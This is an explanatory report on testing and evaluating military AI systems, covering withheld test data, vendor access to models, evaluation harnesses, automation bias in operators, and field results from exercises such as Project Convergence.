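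Another 10,000 pictures might form the validation dataset. The developer uses it to check how well the model is learning and to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how many times the model goes through the training pictures. The model does not learn directly from the validation pictures, but the developer keeps whichever settings score best on them, so the scores gradually come to overstate how well the model would do on new pictures.

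The last 10,000 pictures are the test dataset, used to measure what the model can do after training. Developers and testers share this dataset to evaluate the model consistently. If the company reports a recall of 92% and a government laboratory gets 85% on the same pictures, the choice of pictures can't explain the difference. The laboratory may, for example, be running the compressed model or using a stricter scoring rule.

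All three datasets may come from the same flights over the same desert, so a good score on the shared test dataset is weak evidence that the recogniser works elsewhere. To check whether it does, testers need the independent test dataset, which shares no examples with the other three and is never given to the developer. The army might build it from 5,000 new pictures that fit a defence planning scenario. Some would resemble the training pictures, some would show new conditions, and some would contain errors such as a half-transmitted frame. Under the manual, the dataset may include computer-generated pictures as well as real ones, and it is expected to become more comprehensive over time.

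### Why testers withhold the independent dataset

Suppose the army requires the recogniser to find 90% of tanks, and its true rate on new pictures is 80%. Half of the 1,000 tank pictures in the independent dataset have leaked into the training data, and the recogniser has memorised them. It gets all 500 of those right and 400 of the others, so it scores 90% and passes.

Training and test data can share no examples and still be too similar, because neighbouring frames of a video count as different examples even though they are almost identical. Testers get better protection if they test on flights, places and individual vehicles that appear nowhere in the training data.

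Scores can also leak information about the test pictures. If the developer submits many versions and the testers report every score on the same pictures, the developer can pick the version that happens to score best on them without seeing any. Testers can limit this by restricting the number of submissions, reporting only whether a version passed, or using new pictures for the final test.

Keeping test data secret makes failures harder to fix, because the developer's engineers cannot examine them. Testers might tell the developer that the recogniser does badly on netted tanks in fog, and let the developer collect its own pictures of them. They might also hand over some of the pictures the recogniser got wrong and replace them in the test set with new ones. The developer can then use the old pictures for training, but they no longer count as independent test data.

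### The trusted agent

The independent dataset must not overlap with the training data, but the developer cannot check this without seeing the withheld pictures. The check needs another person or organisation with access to both datasets, which is one reason to have what the Department of Defense manual calls a trusted agent. The programme manager establishes this role with the operational and live-fire test organisations. The agent helps to build and maintain the test datasets, identify data on which the model has not trained, and keep those data in reserve.

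The manual does not define "trusted agent" or state who qualifies. Someone from the programme office would know the system well, but the programme manager usually wants it to pass. A company that also labels the developer's training data would have a more serious conflict of interest. The test organisations help set up the role, so they have a chance to object. They could also ask for a record of everyone who opens the independent dataset, which would help them trace a leak.

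The trusted agent's job becomes harder when data move between programmes. The June 2026 White House memorandum gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models. These exchanges could give testers pictures they could never afford to collect. But if one programme contributes its withheld test pictures, another developer may train a model on them and could later enter it in the first programme's competition. The withheld pictures need a label that keeps them out of any general exchange.

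Sharing a model can create work for testers as well. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, describes what may happen when one service wants to use another's model. The receiving service's testers have their own data, but their labels may differ from the developer's, perhaps using "tracked vehicle" where the developer used "tank" and "personnel carrier". If so, they must convert the labels before they can score the model. The department's manual calls for data cards, short documents that explain how a dataset was created, but Courtney notes that no binding standard requires the labels to be compatible.

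### What testers should ask for in the contract

A developer has little reason to hand over its training data after it has won the contract, unless the contract requires it. The Department of Defense manual therefore tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to:

- the developer's computing environment and the network it uses to keep track of versions
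- the training and validation datasets
- the models, including their architecture (how their parts fit together) and trained parameters
- the training methods, including the choice of hyperparameters
- documents about safety, about the soundness of the software and hardware, and about mission performance
- software that imitates the system, and documents that describe how it connects to other equipment

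Under the manual, testers should get enough detail about the data, models and training to evaluate the developer's performance results. With this access, they could retrain the recogniser on the same 80,000 pictures and see how much its recall varies between training runs. They could also search the training data for pictures from the test range.

The testers advise on the contract, but the programme manager and contracting officials negotiate it. A company may refuse to hand over its model's parameters, or may demand a high price for them, because a competitor with a copy could use the model without paying to develop it. One compromise is to let testers work on the company's premises but not take copies. This protects the company's secrets but leaves the testers dependent on its computers and staff.

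Courtney also reports that a January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told programme managers to enforce modular designs, with enough documentation for outsiders to connect their own software without the main contractor's help. Testers could use such connections to feed stored video into the recogniser and collect its outputs automatically.

### What testers can learn from queries alone

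Testers with query access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs but cannot examine its parameters or training data. This is enough to measure recall, map an operating envelope or estimate pass^*k*, because all of these depend only on what the system does. Full access helps to answer other questions:

| Question | Query access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system work in fog? | Testers run trials | Testers run the same trials |
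| Did the model train on the test pictures? | Testers can find only hints | Testers can search the training data |
| Is this last month's version? | Testers may notice a change in behaviour | Testers can compare the files |
| Why did the recogniser miss a tank? | Testers vary the picture and watch the answer | Testers can also examine the model's internal calculations |
| Which small change to a picture would fool it? | Testers search by trial and error | Testers can calculate promising changes directly |

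Measuring how changes to an image affect a recogniser can be much faster with its parameters than with query access alone. A grey picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains 307,200 brightness values. A tester with query access could change one pixel at a time and see how the recogniser's confidence responds, but this would take more than 300,000 queries. A tester with the parameters can find the effect of a tiny change to each pixel in a single calculation, of the same kind used to adjust a model during training. Cleverer search methods need far fewer queries, but direct calculation is usually still much faster.

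An enemy who captures a drone may be able to copy the recogniser from its computer. Testers who play the enemy but can only query the recogniser would then have less information than the real enemy, so their failure to fool it would be even weaker evidence of safety. Testers should have at least as much access as they expect the enemy to get.

Some systems give testers partial access by reporting the probability of each possible answer. Suppose a language model chooses "north" with a probability of 55%. If the vendor reveals the probabilities, testers can read that figure after one query. Otherwise, they see only the chosen word and need about 380 runs to estimate the figure to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

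Even testers with full access to the recogniser, including its parameters, may be unable to tell why it missed a tank, so they still have to run trials. The *AI Forge report* (2026) from DARPA, the Pentagon's main research agency, lists finding the causes of a model's behaviour as a research challenge, both for people who can look inside the model and for people who can only observe it.

### Commercial frontier models

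Access is hardest to get for large language models from commercial vendors. Vendors of frontier models, the most capable ones, usually keep the weights (the model's parameters) and training data secret. The manual's access rules exclude generative AI. An army can try to buy similar rights, but it is one customer among many, and the vendor could lose its main asset if the weights leaked.

The Pentagon uses frontier models on both classified and unclassified networks. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary. Some of these models are tuned for government use. A tuned model differs from the one the public uses, so public test scores are only indirect evidence about it.

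Testers also need access to the complete installation, which may belong to several companies. If they evaluate the model by itself, they leave out the databases it can search and the permissions that limit it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Anthropic's model Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment, and it could not issue commands to weapons.

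Testers also need a practical way to run many trials. An official told Vincent in September 2026 that GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, had no API, which would let other software send requests to a model. A test team that could reach a model only through GenAI.mil would have to enter every prompt by hand. Running 200 tasks five times each, at two minutes per run, would take more than 33 hours.

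Approval for a network can involve security testing, which typically examines whether outsiders could steal data or take control of the system. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of such testing. An officer who relies on the product's summaries also needs to know how often they are right, which requires testing it on the officer's own tasks.

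#### Keeping test questions secret

A vendor trains its models on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes test questions and answers, a model may have memorised them, and testers who cannot search the training data have no sure way to find out. They can, however, write new questions of similar difficulty and compare the scores. If a model gets 90% of the old questions right and 75% of the new ones, leaked answers are a likely explanation, though the new questions may be harder.

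Testers can avoid part of the problem by never publishing their questions. NIST took this approach with a civilian evaluation platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But if the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives every question as soon as testers ask it. Even without the answers, its staff could work out good ones and train the next version on them.

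An army can prevent this by running the test on its own network or by restricting what the vendor may keep. The Pentagon already restricts vendors this way when their AI services help write its proprietary software. MeriTalk reports that rules that took effect in September 2026 require contractual guarantees that vendors will not share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models. Designated officials must also be able to audit the use of these services. The rules apply to programming tools rather than models under test, but a test contract could include the same terms.

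#### Noticing when the vendor changes the model

A vendor can replace a model without changing its name. Testers with query access can repeat a fixed set of tasks and watch for a change, but small changes are hard to detect. If the success rate falls from 90% to 85%, they need about 680 independent trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

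If the government holds the model's files, it can calculate a digital fingerprint for each one, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Comparing fingerprints then reveals any alteration, however small its effect. Testers also have to fingerprint the standing instructions and content filters around the model, since a vendor can change the answers by editing these without changing the weights. Fingerprints are less useful when the vendor runs the model on its own servers, because the army must trust the vendor to report them accurately.

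Even approved changes put testers under time pressure, and the vendor may release a new version before they gain access to the last one. Hegseth's January memorandum calls for the latest models to be available within 30 days after their public release, while Courtney finds that permission to run software on a service's network routinely takes three to six months or longer.

### The evaluation harness

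The common test harness that the Defense Innovation Unit sought in March 2026 would solve some of these problems by letting the government test any vendor's model with its own tools. The unit ran the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) lists the parts the two offices requested: one that connects to the model, one that runs the tasks, a scoring system, a reporting tool, and a monitoring tool that automatically takes in and evaluates new models. The harness would have to work on ordinary networks, in classified clouds, and on computers with no outside connection. Running it on a closed government network could keep the test questions from the vendor, as long as nobody sends the vendor the logs.

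The offices also wanted methods for writing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scoring rules) for unclassified, secret and top secret work. The benchmarks were meant to resist gaming and separate good models from mediocre ones. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, developers would use open models to set the baselines. This makes sense because anyone can download an open model and keep the same copy for years, so if its score on a benchmark suddenly rises, the benchmark or the harness must have changed.

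The Federation of American Scientists paper *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends a similar move from vendor-led and ad hoc evaluations to testing led by the department. Vendors can reasonably object that outsiders may underestimate a model by using it badly, for example by giving it poor instructions. Testers could let each vendor submit its preferred instructions and settings before the test, then exclude the vendor from the trials.

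Peck notes that the test harness must not favour any vendor or type of model. A harness that accepts every vendor's model will probably query most of them without examining their internals, so it would standardise query access but not replace the right to inspect weights or training data. The AI under test must have no way to access the scoring material.

Proposals were due by 24 March 2026. No contract award, finished harness or test result appears to have been made public by early December. The June memorandum called for a plan within 90 days for another facility, an AI test range for national security, subject to funding.

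### Who may change or disable a fielded system

After a system enters service, test results remain useful only if the unit still has the system that the testers examined. NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum, orders the national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that nobody may disable, degrade or modify such a system without prior approval.

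Under the fact sheet's wording, a vendor would need approval for every change, but the memorandum requires it only for material changes and does not define "material". A vendor might consider a stricter content filter a minor update, even though it could make a planning tool refuse to discuss artillery. A contract could settle this by requiring approval for any change to the weights, instructions, filters or connected tools, and letting the government decide which changes need new trials.

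The memorandum covers what a vendor is able to do as well as what it does, but allows agencies to meet the rule "through contractual clauses or other means". A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can switch them off even if it has promised not to, so a copy on a government network gives stronger protection. Anthropic argued in April 2026, in a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, that it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). It also said that it had no view of the deployed model and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models before deployment, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). These are one party's statements in a lawsuit, but testers with access to the installation could check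 most of them, for example by looking for any connection back to the company.

In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes contract termination as the backstop. The threat of termination may deter a vendor, but it would not restore a planning tool that stopped working during an operation. The unit would need a stored copy or another vendor's replacement, and testers would need to have tried the replacement beforehand.

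As far as the law permits, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Testers could therefore keep access to an excluded company's model, for example to compare it with its replacement.

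## Does an accurate AI make its users more accurate?

Even if a unit has exactly the system that the testers examined, the unit's accuracy can differ from the system's because an operator can accept a wrong answer or overrule a right one.

Suppose the drone's recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 900 right. An operator looks at each picture and either accepts the label or reverses it. Let *a* be the recogniser's correctness rate, *c* the share of its errors that the operator catches, and *w* the share of its right labels that the operator wrongly reverses. Then

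team's correctness rate = *a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

| Errors caught (*c*) | Right labels reversed (*w*) | Team's correctness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 95% |
| 50% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 86% |
| 80% | 2% | 96.2% |

When a recogniser is right 90% of the time, an operator who corrects half of its errors but also reverses one in ten of its right labels is less accurate than someone who accepts every label. There are nine right labels for every wrong one, so the operator improves on the recogniser only if *c*, the share of wrong labels corrected, is more than nine times *w*, the share of right labels reversed. If the recogniser is right 99% of the time, *c* must be more than 99 times *w*.

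Operators may also check a system's output less as the system improves. If a new version raises the recogniser's accuracy from 90% to 95%, but operators who used to catch 60% of its errors now catch only 10%, the team's accuracy falls from 96% to 95.5%. Researchers call this kind of over-reliance "automation bias". The opposite, rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, is called "algorithm aversion".

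The formula gives all errors equal weight. An operator who wrongly rules out ten army trucks as targets but stops an attack on a bus lowers the team's correctness rate, yet most commanders would still want to keep that operator.

### Comparing people, AI and the two together

Testers compare people alone, AI alone, and people using the AI to find out what the AI contributes. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted its test harness to make this comparison. Scoring 92% with the AI is an improvement for operators who score 85% alone, but a decline for those who score 95%. If the AI scores 96% by itself, the operators are making its results worse.

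Operators who see the same pictures twice may remember them, and a fresh set may be easier. Testers can deal with both problems by splitting the pictures into two sets and assigning operators at random to four groups:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, alone | Set B, with AI |
| 2 | Set B, alone | Set A, with AI |
| 3 | Set A, with AI | Set B, alone |
| 4 | Set B, with AI | Set A, alone |

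Each set then appears equally often with and without the AI, and practice in the first session helps both conditions equally. The AI labels both sets by itself for the third comparison.

A test needs enough operators, however many pictures each one sees. If operators' true rates of catching errors typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, a test with ten operators estimates that average with a standard error of at least 6.3 points, and adding pictures cannot reduce it further. The test also needs enough wrong advice. A recogniser that is right 90% of the time makes only about ten errors in 100 pictures. Testers can add pictures that it gets wrong, but operators who see an error every few minutes will probably trust it less than they would in service.

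Testers should measure at least:

- the quality of the final decisions, with more weight on the more harmful errors
- the time to a decision, including the time spent checking the AI's advice
- the operators' workload
- the share of wrong advice that operators accept
- the share of right advice that they reject

The last two need the right denominator. An operator who accepts 40 of the 100 wrong labels has accepted 40% of the wrong advice. A report could also truthfully state that the operator accepted wrong advice in 4% of all 1,000 cases, which makes the error rate look ten times lower.

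The Department of Defense manual for AI requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also lists "workload" as a measure but defines it as how much work the system can handle, so testers have to measure the operator's workload separately, under the manual's provision for cognitive and physiological assessments.

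Richard and colleagues review studies in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. A light workload is therefore not always a good sign, and a test without automation failures would show only the benefits.

### Do people notice wrong advice?

The largest experiment on this question in a military scenario, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

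Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle group to beginners' overconfidence. These figures include people who correctly changed a wrong answer, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

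In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where people could check the advice against the picture, their model predicted that cadets would switch to the AI's answer in 8.3% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

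Military training may explain some of that gap, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from other differences between the groups. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and knew more about AI. They also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, little better than guessing. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but the groups may have differed in ways they did not adjust for.

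Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading because it seems to count cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer as rejecting right advice. If the figure were accurate, aversion would be a much bigger problem than automation bias. With 236 cadets, five easy aircraft each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The percentage is based on 516, so it must cover nearly all of them, including those in which the cadet had already given the AI's answer.

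Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they were told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. This suggests that some users will adjust their trust if an army tells them how well a system did in tests, which helps only if the tests covered the conditions those users face.

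Neither experiment closely resembles military service. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which made them look at the aircraft first. An operator whose screen already shows a label may never form a separate opinion. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Cadets might therefore catch a smaller share of the errors made by a recogniser that is usually right.

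### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, with professional crews. Software teams have about two weeks to build AI tools that propose plans for tasks such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. The Air Force reported that in the first trial, in mid-2025, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

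Accounts of the second trial, held that summer, are less consistent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general on the programme as saying that human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. But not all of the AI's plans would have worked, and the faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as being as accurate as humans.

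The time saved depends on how long people take to find such faults. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking one company's output at one minute per solution would take more than 100 hours.

The third trial involved crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the options from people working without AI. AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people working without AI took about 19 minutes.

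The gap is large, but it compares the best of several tools with crews doing unfamiliar work. The scenario was "not typically covered in Air Force training", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which had contributed to errors in the second trial. Staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

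The published results also don't give the share of viable plans when crews used the tools, which is the figure that matters most here. The second trial compared crews with and without AI on speed, quantity and quality, but the accuracy result the department released was for the software alone. One officer in the third trial described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. The combined result could be better than 97% if crews fixed the remaining faults, or worse if they trusted the tools too much or spoiled good plans.

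People who wrote viable plans less than half the time may still choose well among the AI's plans, because checking a plan can be easier than writing one, and an officer who wrongly rejects a good plan can get another within a minute. Only a test of the crews' final choices can show whether they do.

Results from 2026 have not filled the gap. In May, the Air Force held a larger event, MASH, which combined several AI tools. Its director told DefenseScoop that the early trend was faster decisions, but analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a sprint with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew in which researchers collected workload data, but it gives no accuracy results.

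### Why a high approval rate proves little

Once a system is in service, an army can easily count how often its officers approve the AI's recommendations. Suppose an officer approves 900 of 1,000 recommendations in January and rejects the other 100, all of which are wrong. By June, the officer approves 980 of 1,000. There are at least two possible reasons:

| June results | The AI improved | The officer checks less |
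|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 980 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Total approved | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 80 |

In both cases, the officer approves 98% of the recommendations and has good reasons for all 20 rejections. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. These records can show that an officer is still checking some recommendations, but here the army can tell the two cases apart only by examining approvals. If independent experts rechecked 100 approvals chosen at random, they would find about eight errors in one case and none in the other.

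A low approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the AI may give poor advice or the officer may distrust good advice, so experts also need to recheck some rejections.

The army should also record how much time officers have to review each recommendation. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps reassigning tasks as units' circumstances change. The system determines how many recommendations each officer must review, whatever the size of the staff, so officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. At 120 recommendations an hour, an officer has 30 seconds for each. If the officer approves almost all of them, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

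### Can armies make people check better?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and working procedures. The West Point results are consistent with that. But the nine-country results suggest caution about short courses, since people with a moderate AI background were more easily swayed than people with almost none. An army can test a course by giving it to a random half of its operators and comparing how much wrong advice each half accepts.

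Interface design can help by encouraging users to check the evidence themselves. Kahn and colleagues report that such designs are the most effective, citing a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. For example, the drone's screen could hide the recogniser's label until the operator has chosen one. This takes extra time, so a unit might do it only before a strike. Adding an explanation to each label is less reliable, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

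Armed forces can directly measure how well operators check an AI's output by planting errors in it. Software occasionally replaces a correct label with a wrong one, records whether the operator catches it, and restores the correct label before anyone acts on it. If operators catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 50% to 70%, provided the results are independent. Experiments have similarly given people deliberately wrong advice, but no armed force appears to have published results from planting errors in fielded systems.

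A rate measured with planted errors applies to real errors only if the two are equally hard to spot. Officers who catch a plan that sends tanks on an air mission may still miss an unsuitable sensor. Frequent planted errors also make operators more alert than they would be if errors were rare. Planting errors is safer in exercises than in combat, where a software fault could leave one in place, but operators may be more careful in exercises because they know that someone is watching.

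Operators who expect planted errors may also start to reject good advice. Suppose a recogniser is right 90% of the time, and its operators catch 40% of its errors and reverse 1% of its correct labels. Once they know errors are being planted, they catch 80% of the errors but reverse 6% of the correct labels. The team's accuracy falls from 93.1% to 92.6%.

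## How well have test results predicted performance in the field?

Armies test a system because they expect it to do about as well in service as it does in trials. To check this for the tank recogniser, an army would need its correctness rates in tests and in the field, for the same version and under the same scoring rule. Public accounts of military AI rarely give either rate. Most describe what broke during an exercise or how many targets a force struck in a war, which can reveal serious problems but can't show how accurate the AI was.

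### The test director's report for 2025

The most systematic public record is the annual report of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, DOT&E could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four fully effective. It found three of 13 suitable. Over the previous nine years, 53% were fully effective and 48% were suitable. With only 11 systems, the underlying rate of full effectiveness could be anywhere from 11% to 69%, so 2025 was not necessarily worse than earlier years.

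Over the ten years, the office found only 93 of the 178 systems it assessed fully effective, so a system that gets through developmental testing may not pass operational testing. The totals cover missiles, trucks and personnel software as well as AI, and they come from tests, not combat.

The office also judged the tests themselves and found 16 of 26 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. One reason tests fell short was that the system tested differed from the one in service.

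The report's autonomous systems include a family of small drones that Army aircraft would launch in flight. The Army wanted them to find enemy air defences, act as decoys, and redistribute their tasks if the group lost a member. It scheduled an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but cancelled it because the technology was immature. DOT&E did not specify whether the autonomy or some other part was immature. In the previous year's report, its *Future Unmanned Aircraft System* chapter still gave the summer of 2026 as the expected date for a demonstration. The Army then moved the work to a faster purchasing route for urgent needs, and DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme in July 2025. Without that demonstration, there is no operational result to compare with the drones' later performance.

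The report also asks for more staff skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, although the Pentagon had cut the office's staff in May 2025. Outsiders may find future reports harder to get. The Pentagon has removed the public links to the annual reports, calling the removal a security measure. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still online, but a Pentagon official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public.

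### Project Convergence in the Mojave

The sixth "capstone" event of Project Convergence, the US Army's series of large experiments with new technology, took place at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026), nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations against an American regiment that played the enemy and could act freely. The Army's main interest was Next Generation Command and Control, software that combines battlefield data and uses AI to help with planning and logistics.

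The temperature approached 43°C and by one account reached 50.5°C. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, reported that servers overheated and that batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers wrapped antennas in T-shirts soaked in ice water. Some drones flew behind rocky ridges and lost contact with their operators.

DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) gives the fullest account of the drones. One soldier had to keep Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone moving because it overheated if it stayed in the air too long while searching for targets. Anduril lists a range of more than 12 miles, but the soldier had flown it less than half that distance. Heat and hills were part of the reason, but the drones also shared airspace with a whole division's aircraft, so soldiers had limited time slots and chose to make more flights over shorter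 distances. When the opposing force jammed the drones, the video became unreliable until the operators flew them higher.

Some equipment performed well. A larger, water-cooled drone worked both by day and at night. Scouts flying another model had no crashes at Fort Irwin after they began using a tripod-mounted antenna. A Shadow drone kept its link while the opposing force tried to jam it.

The exercise produced almost no public evidence about how well AI on a drone recognises targets, because soldiers identified targets themselves from the drones' video. Some drones could track a target automatically, but the soldiers decided what to strike. The Journal also reported that the drones were not fully autonomous and that AI did not help their operators. Minval concludes that American AI systems proved unable to fight, but its examples mostly concern servers, batteries, antennas and radio links.

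The Journal was more positive about AI in intelligence work, finding that AI tools had greatly sped up analysis and target selection. Minval reports that this happened in the exercise, but another summary of the same article, Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* ("Desert exercises reveal weaknesses of modern American weapons"), reports that it happened in real operations. Sky News Arabia also cites military officials as saying that data-sharing technology cut the time needed to plan missions and brief troops by two-thirds.

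Some soldiers also temporarily lost access to parts of the command software, Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported. The division's commander called the software ready but unfinished, and much better than in previous tests, according to GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish summary of the coverage.

These accounts give speeds but no error rates. The same is true of an officer's claim in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a decision that might once have taken two or three hours took three minutes at African Lion, a 2026 exercise in Morocco. As in the Air Force's planning experiments, the time saved is easy to measure, but measuring accuracy requires someone to establish afterwards what the right decision was.

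The Army kept the companies' staff out of the training area so that soldiers had to manage alone. This made the exercise more realistic but the failures harder to explain. One soldier said Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone had a 30-second delay and took up to ten minutes to assemble or take apart. Teledyne called the delay "suspect" and said the operators had had very little training. The Army's evaluators compare soldiers' complaints with digital logs to settle such questions, but they concentrated on the command software and had no results to share when DefenseScoop asked.

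### When a test in one place fails to predict another

The Army also held the first Project Convergence in desert heat in 2020. Its commander said that a force that could accomplish its mission there could do it "almost anywhere on Earth", according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). Later experience suggests otherwise, because different climates damage equipment in different ways. In Alaska, tablets often crack at around −40 degrees and batteries drain rapidly, a brigade commander said in Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* (2026). Many drones there could fly for at most ten minutes at full throttle.

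Hawaii provides a more direct example of a test that failed to predict field performance. According to Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*, a senior soldier in the 25th Infantry Division said that some drone models tested elsewhere broke down soon after arriving in Hawaii's hot, salty air. Without the number of drones and flights, nobody can calculate how much worse they did. The explanation is that the earlier tests had shown the drones worked in conditions different from Hawaii's.

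In another trial, in June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit tested drones from a handful of companies on an Army range in Alaska (Albon, 2025, *Jammed and confused*). UAS Vision's reprint, *Jammed and Confused*, describes one drone that repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Another company's drone flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Neither company's system performed well under electronic attack, and an official said it was too early to diagnose why.

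### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025, more than a dozen of Anduril's drone boats failed during a Navy exercise off California. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible deaths, according to *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025). That summer, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed jet fighter in a ground test. Anduril replied that such tests are meant to find faults.

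The reply is fair if the exercise was a developmental test. A company that never sees a failure may be testing too gently, and it is better to find a fault off California than in a war. The reply is less convincing if the Navy was testing whether sailors could already rely on the boats. In either case, a repaired boat needs new trials.

A failure rate depends on the number of voyages as well as the number of failures. Thirteen failures would be a rate of 87% if 15 boats had each made one voyage, but 0.65% if 40 boats had each made 50 voyages. A count of failed boats also does not show whether the fault was in the autonomy software, the engines or the communications.

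### Separating the AI from everything around it

A mission with the tank recogniser can fail before the AI sees a picture. Suppose the drone stays cool and charged on 70% of missions, its radio link holds on 80% of those, and the recogniser finds the tank on 90% of the rest. The share of missions that succeed is

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 50.4%

A perfect recogniser would raise the mission success rate to only 56%, while a drone that never overheated or ran out of power would raise it to 72%. The army would therefore gain much more from better cooling and batteries than from a better recogniser. If testers record only whether each mission succeeded, they can't tell which part to fix.

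Sorting the reported failures in this way leaves little that clearly concerns AI:

| What went wrong | Where | Part that failed | Evidence about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone overheated | Mojave, 2026 | Cooling | None |
| Drones lost contact behind ridges | Mojave, 2026 | Radio link | None about recognition, but the drones still depended on operators |
| Soldiers lost access to parts of the command software | Mojave, 2026 | Network or software | Unclear |
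| Tablets cracked and batteries drained | Alaska, 2026 | Hardware | None |
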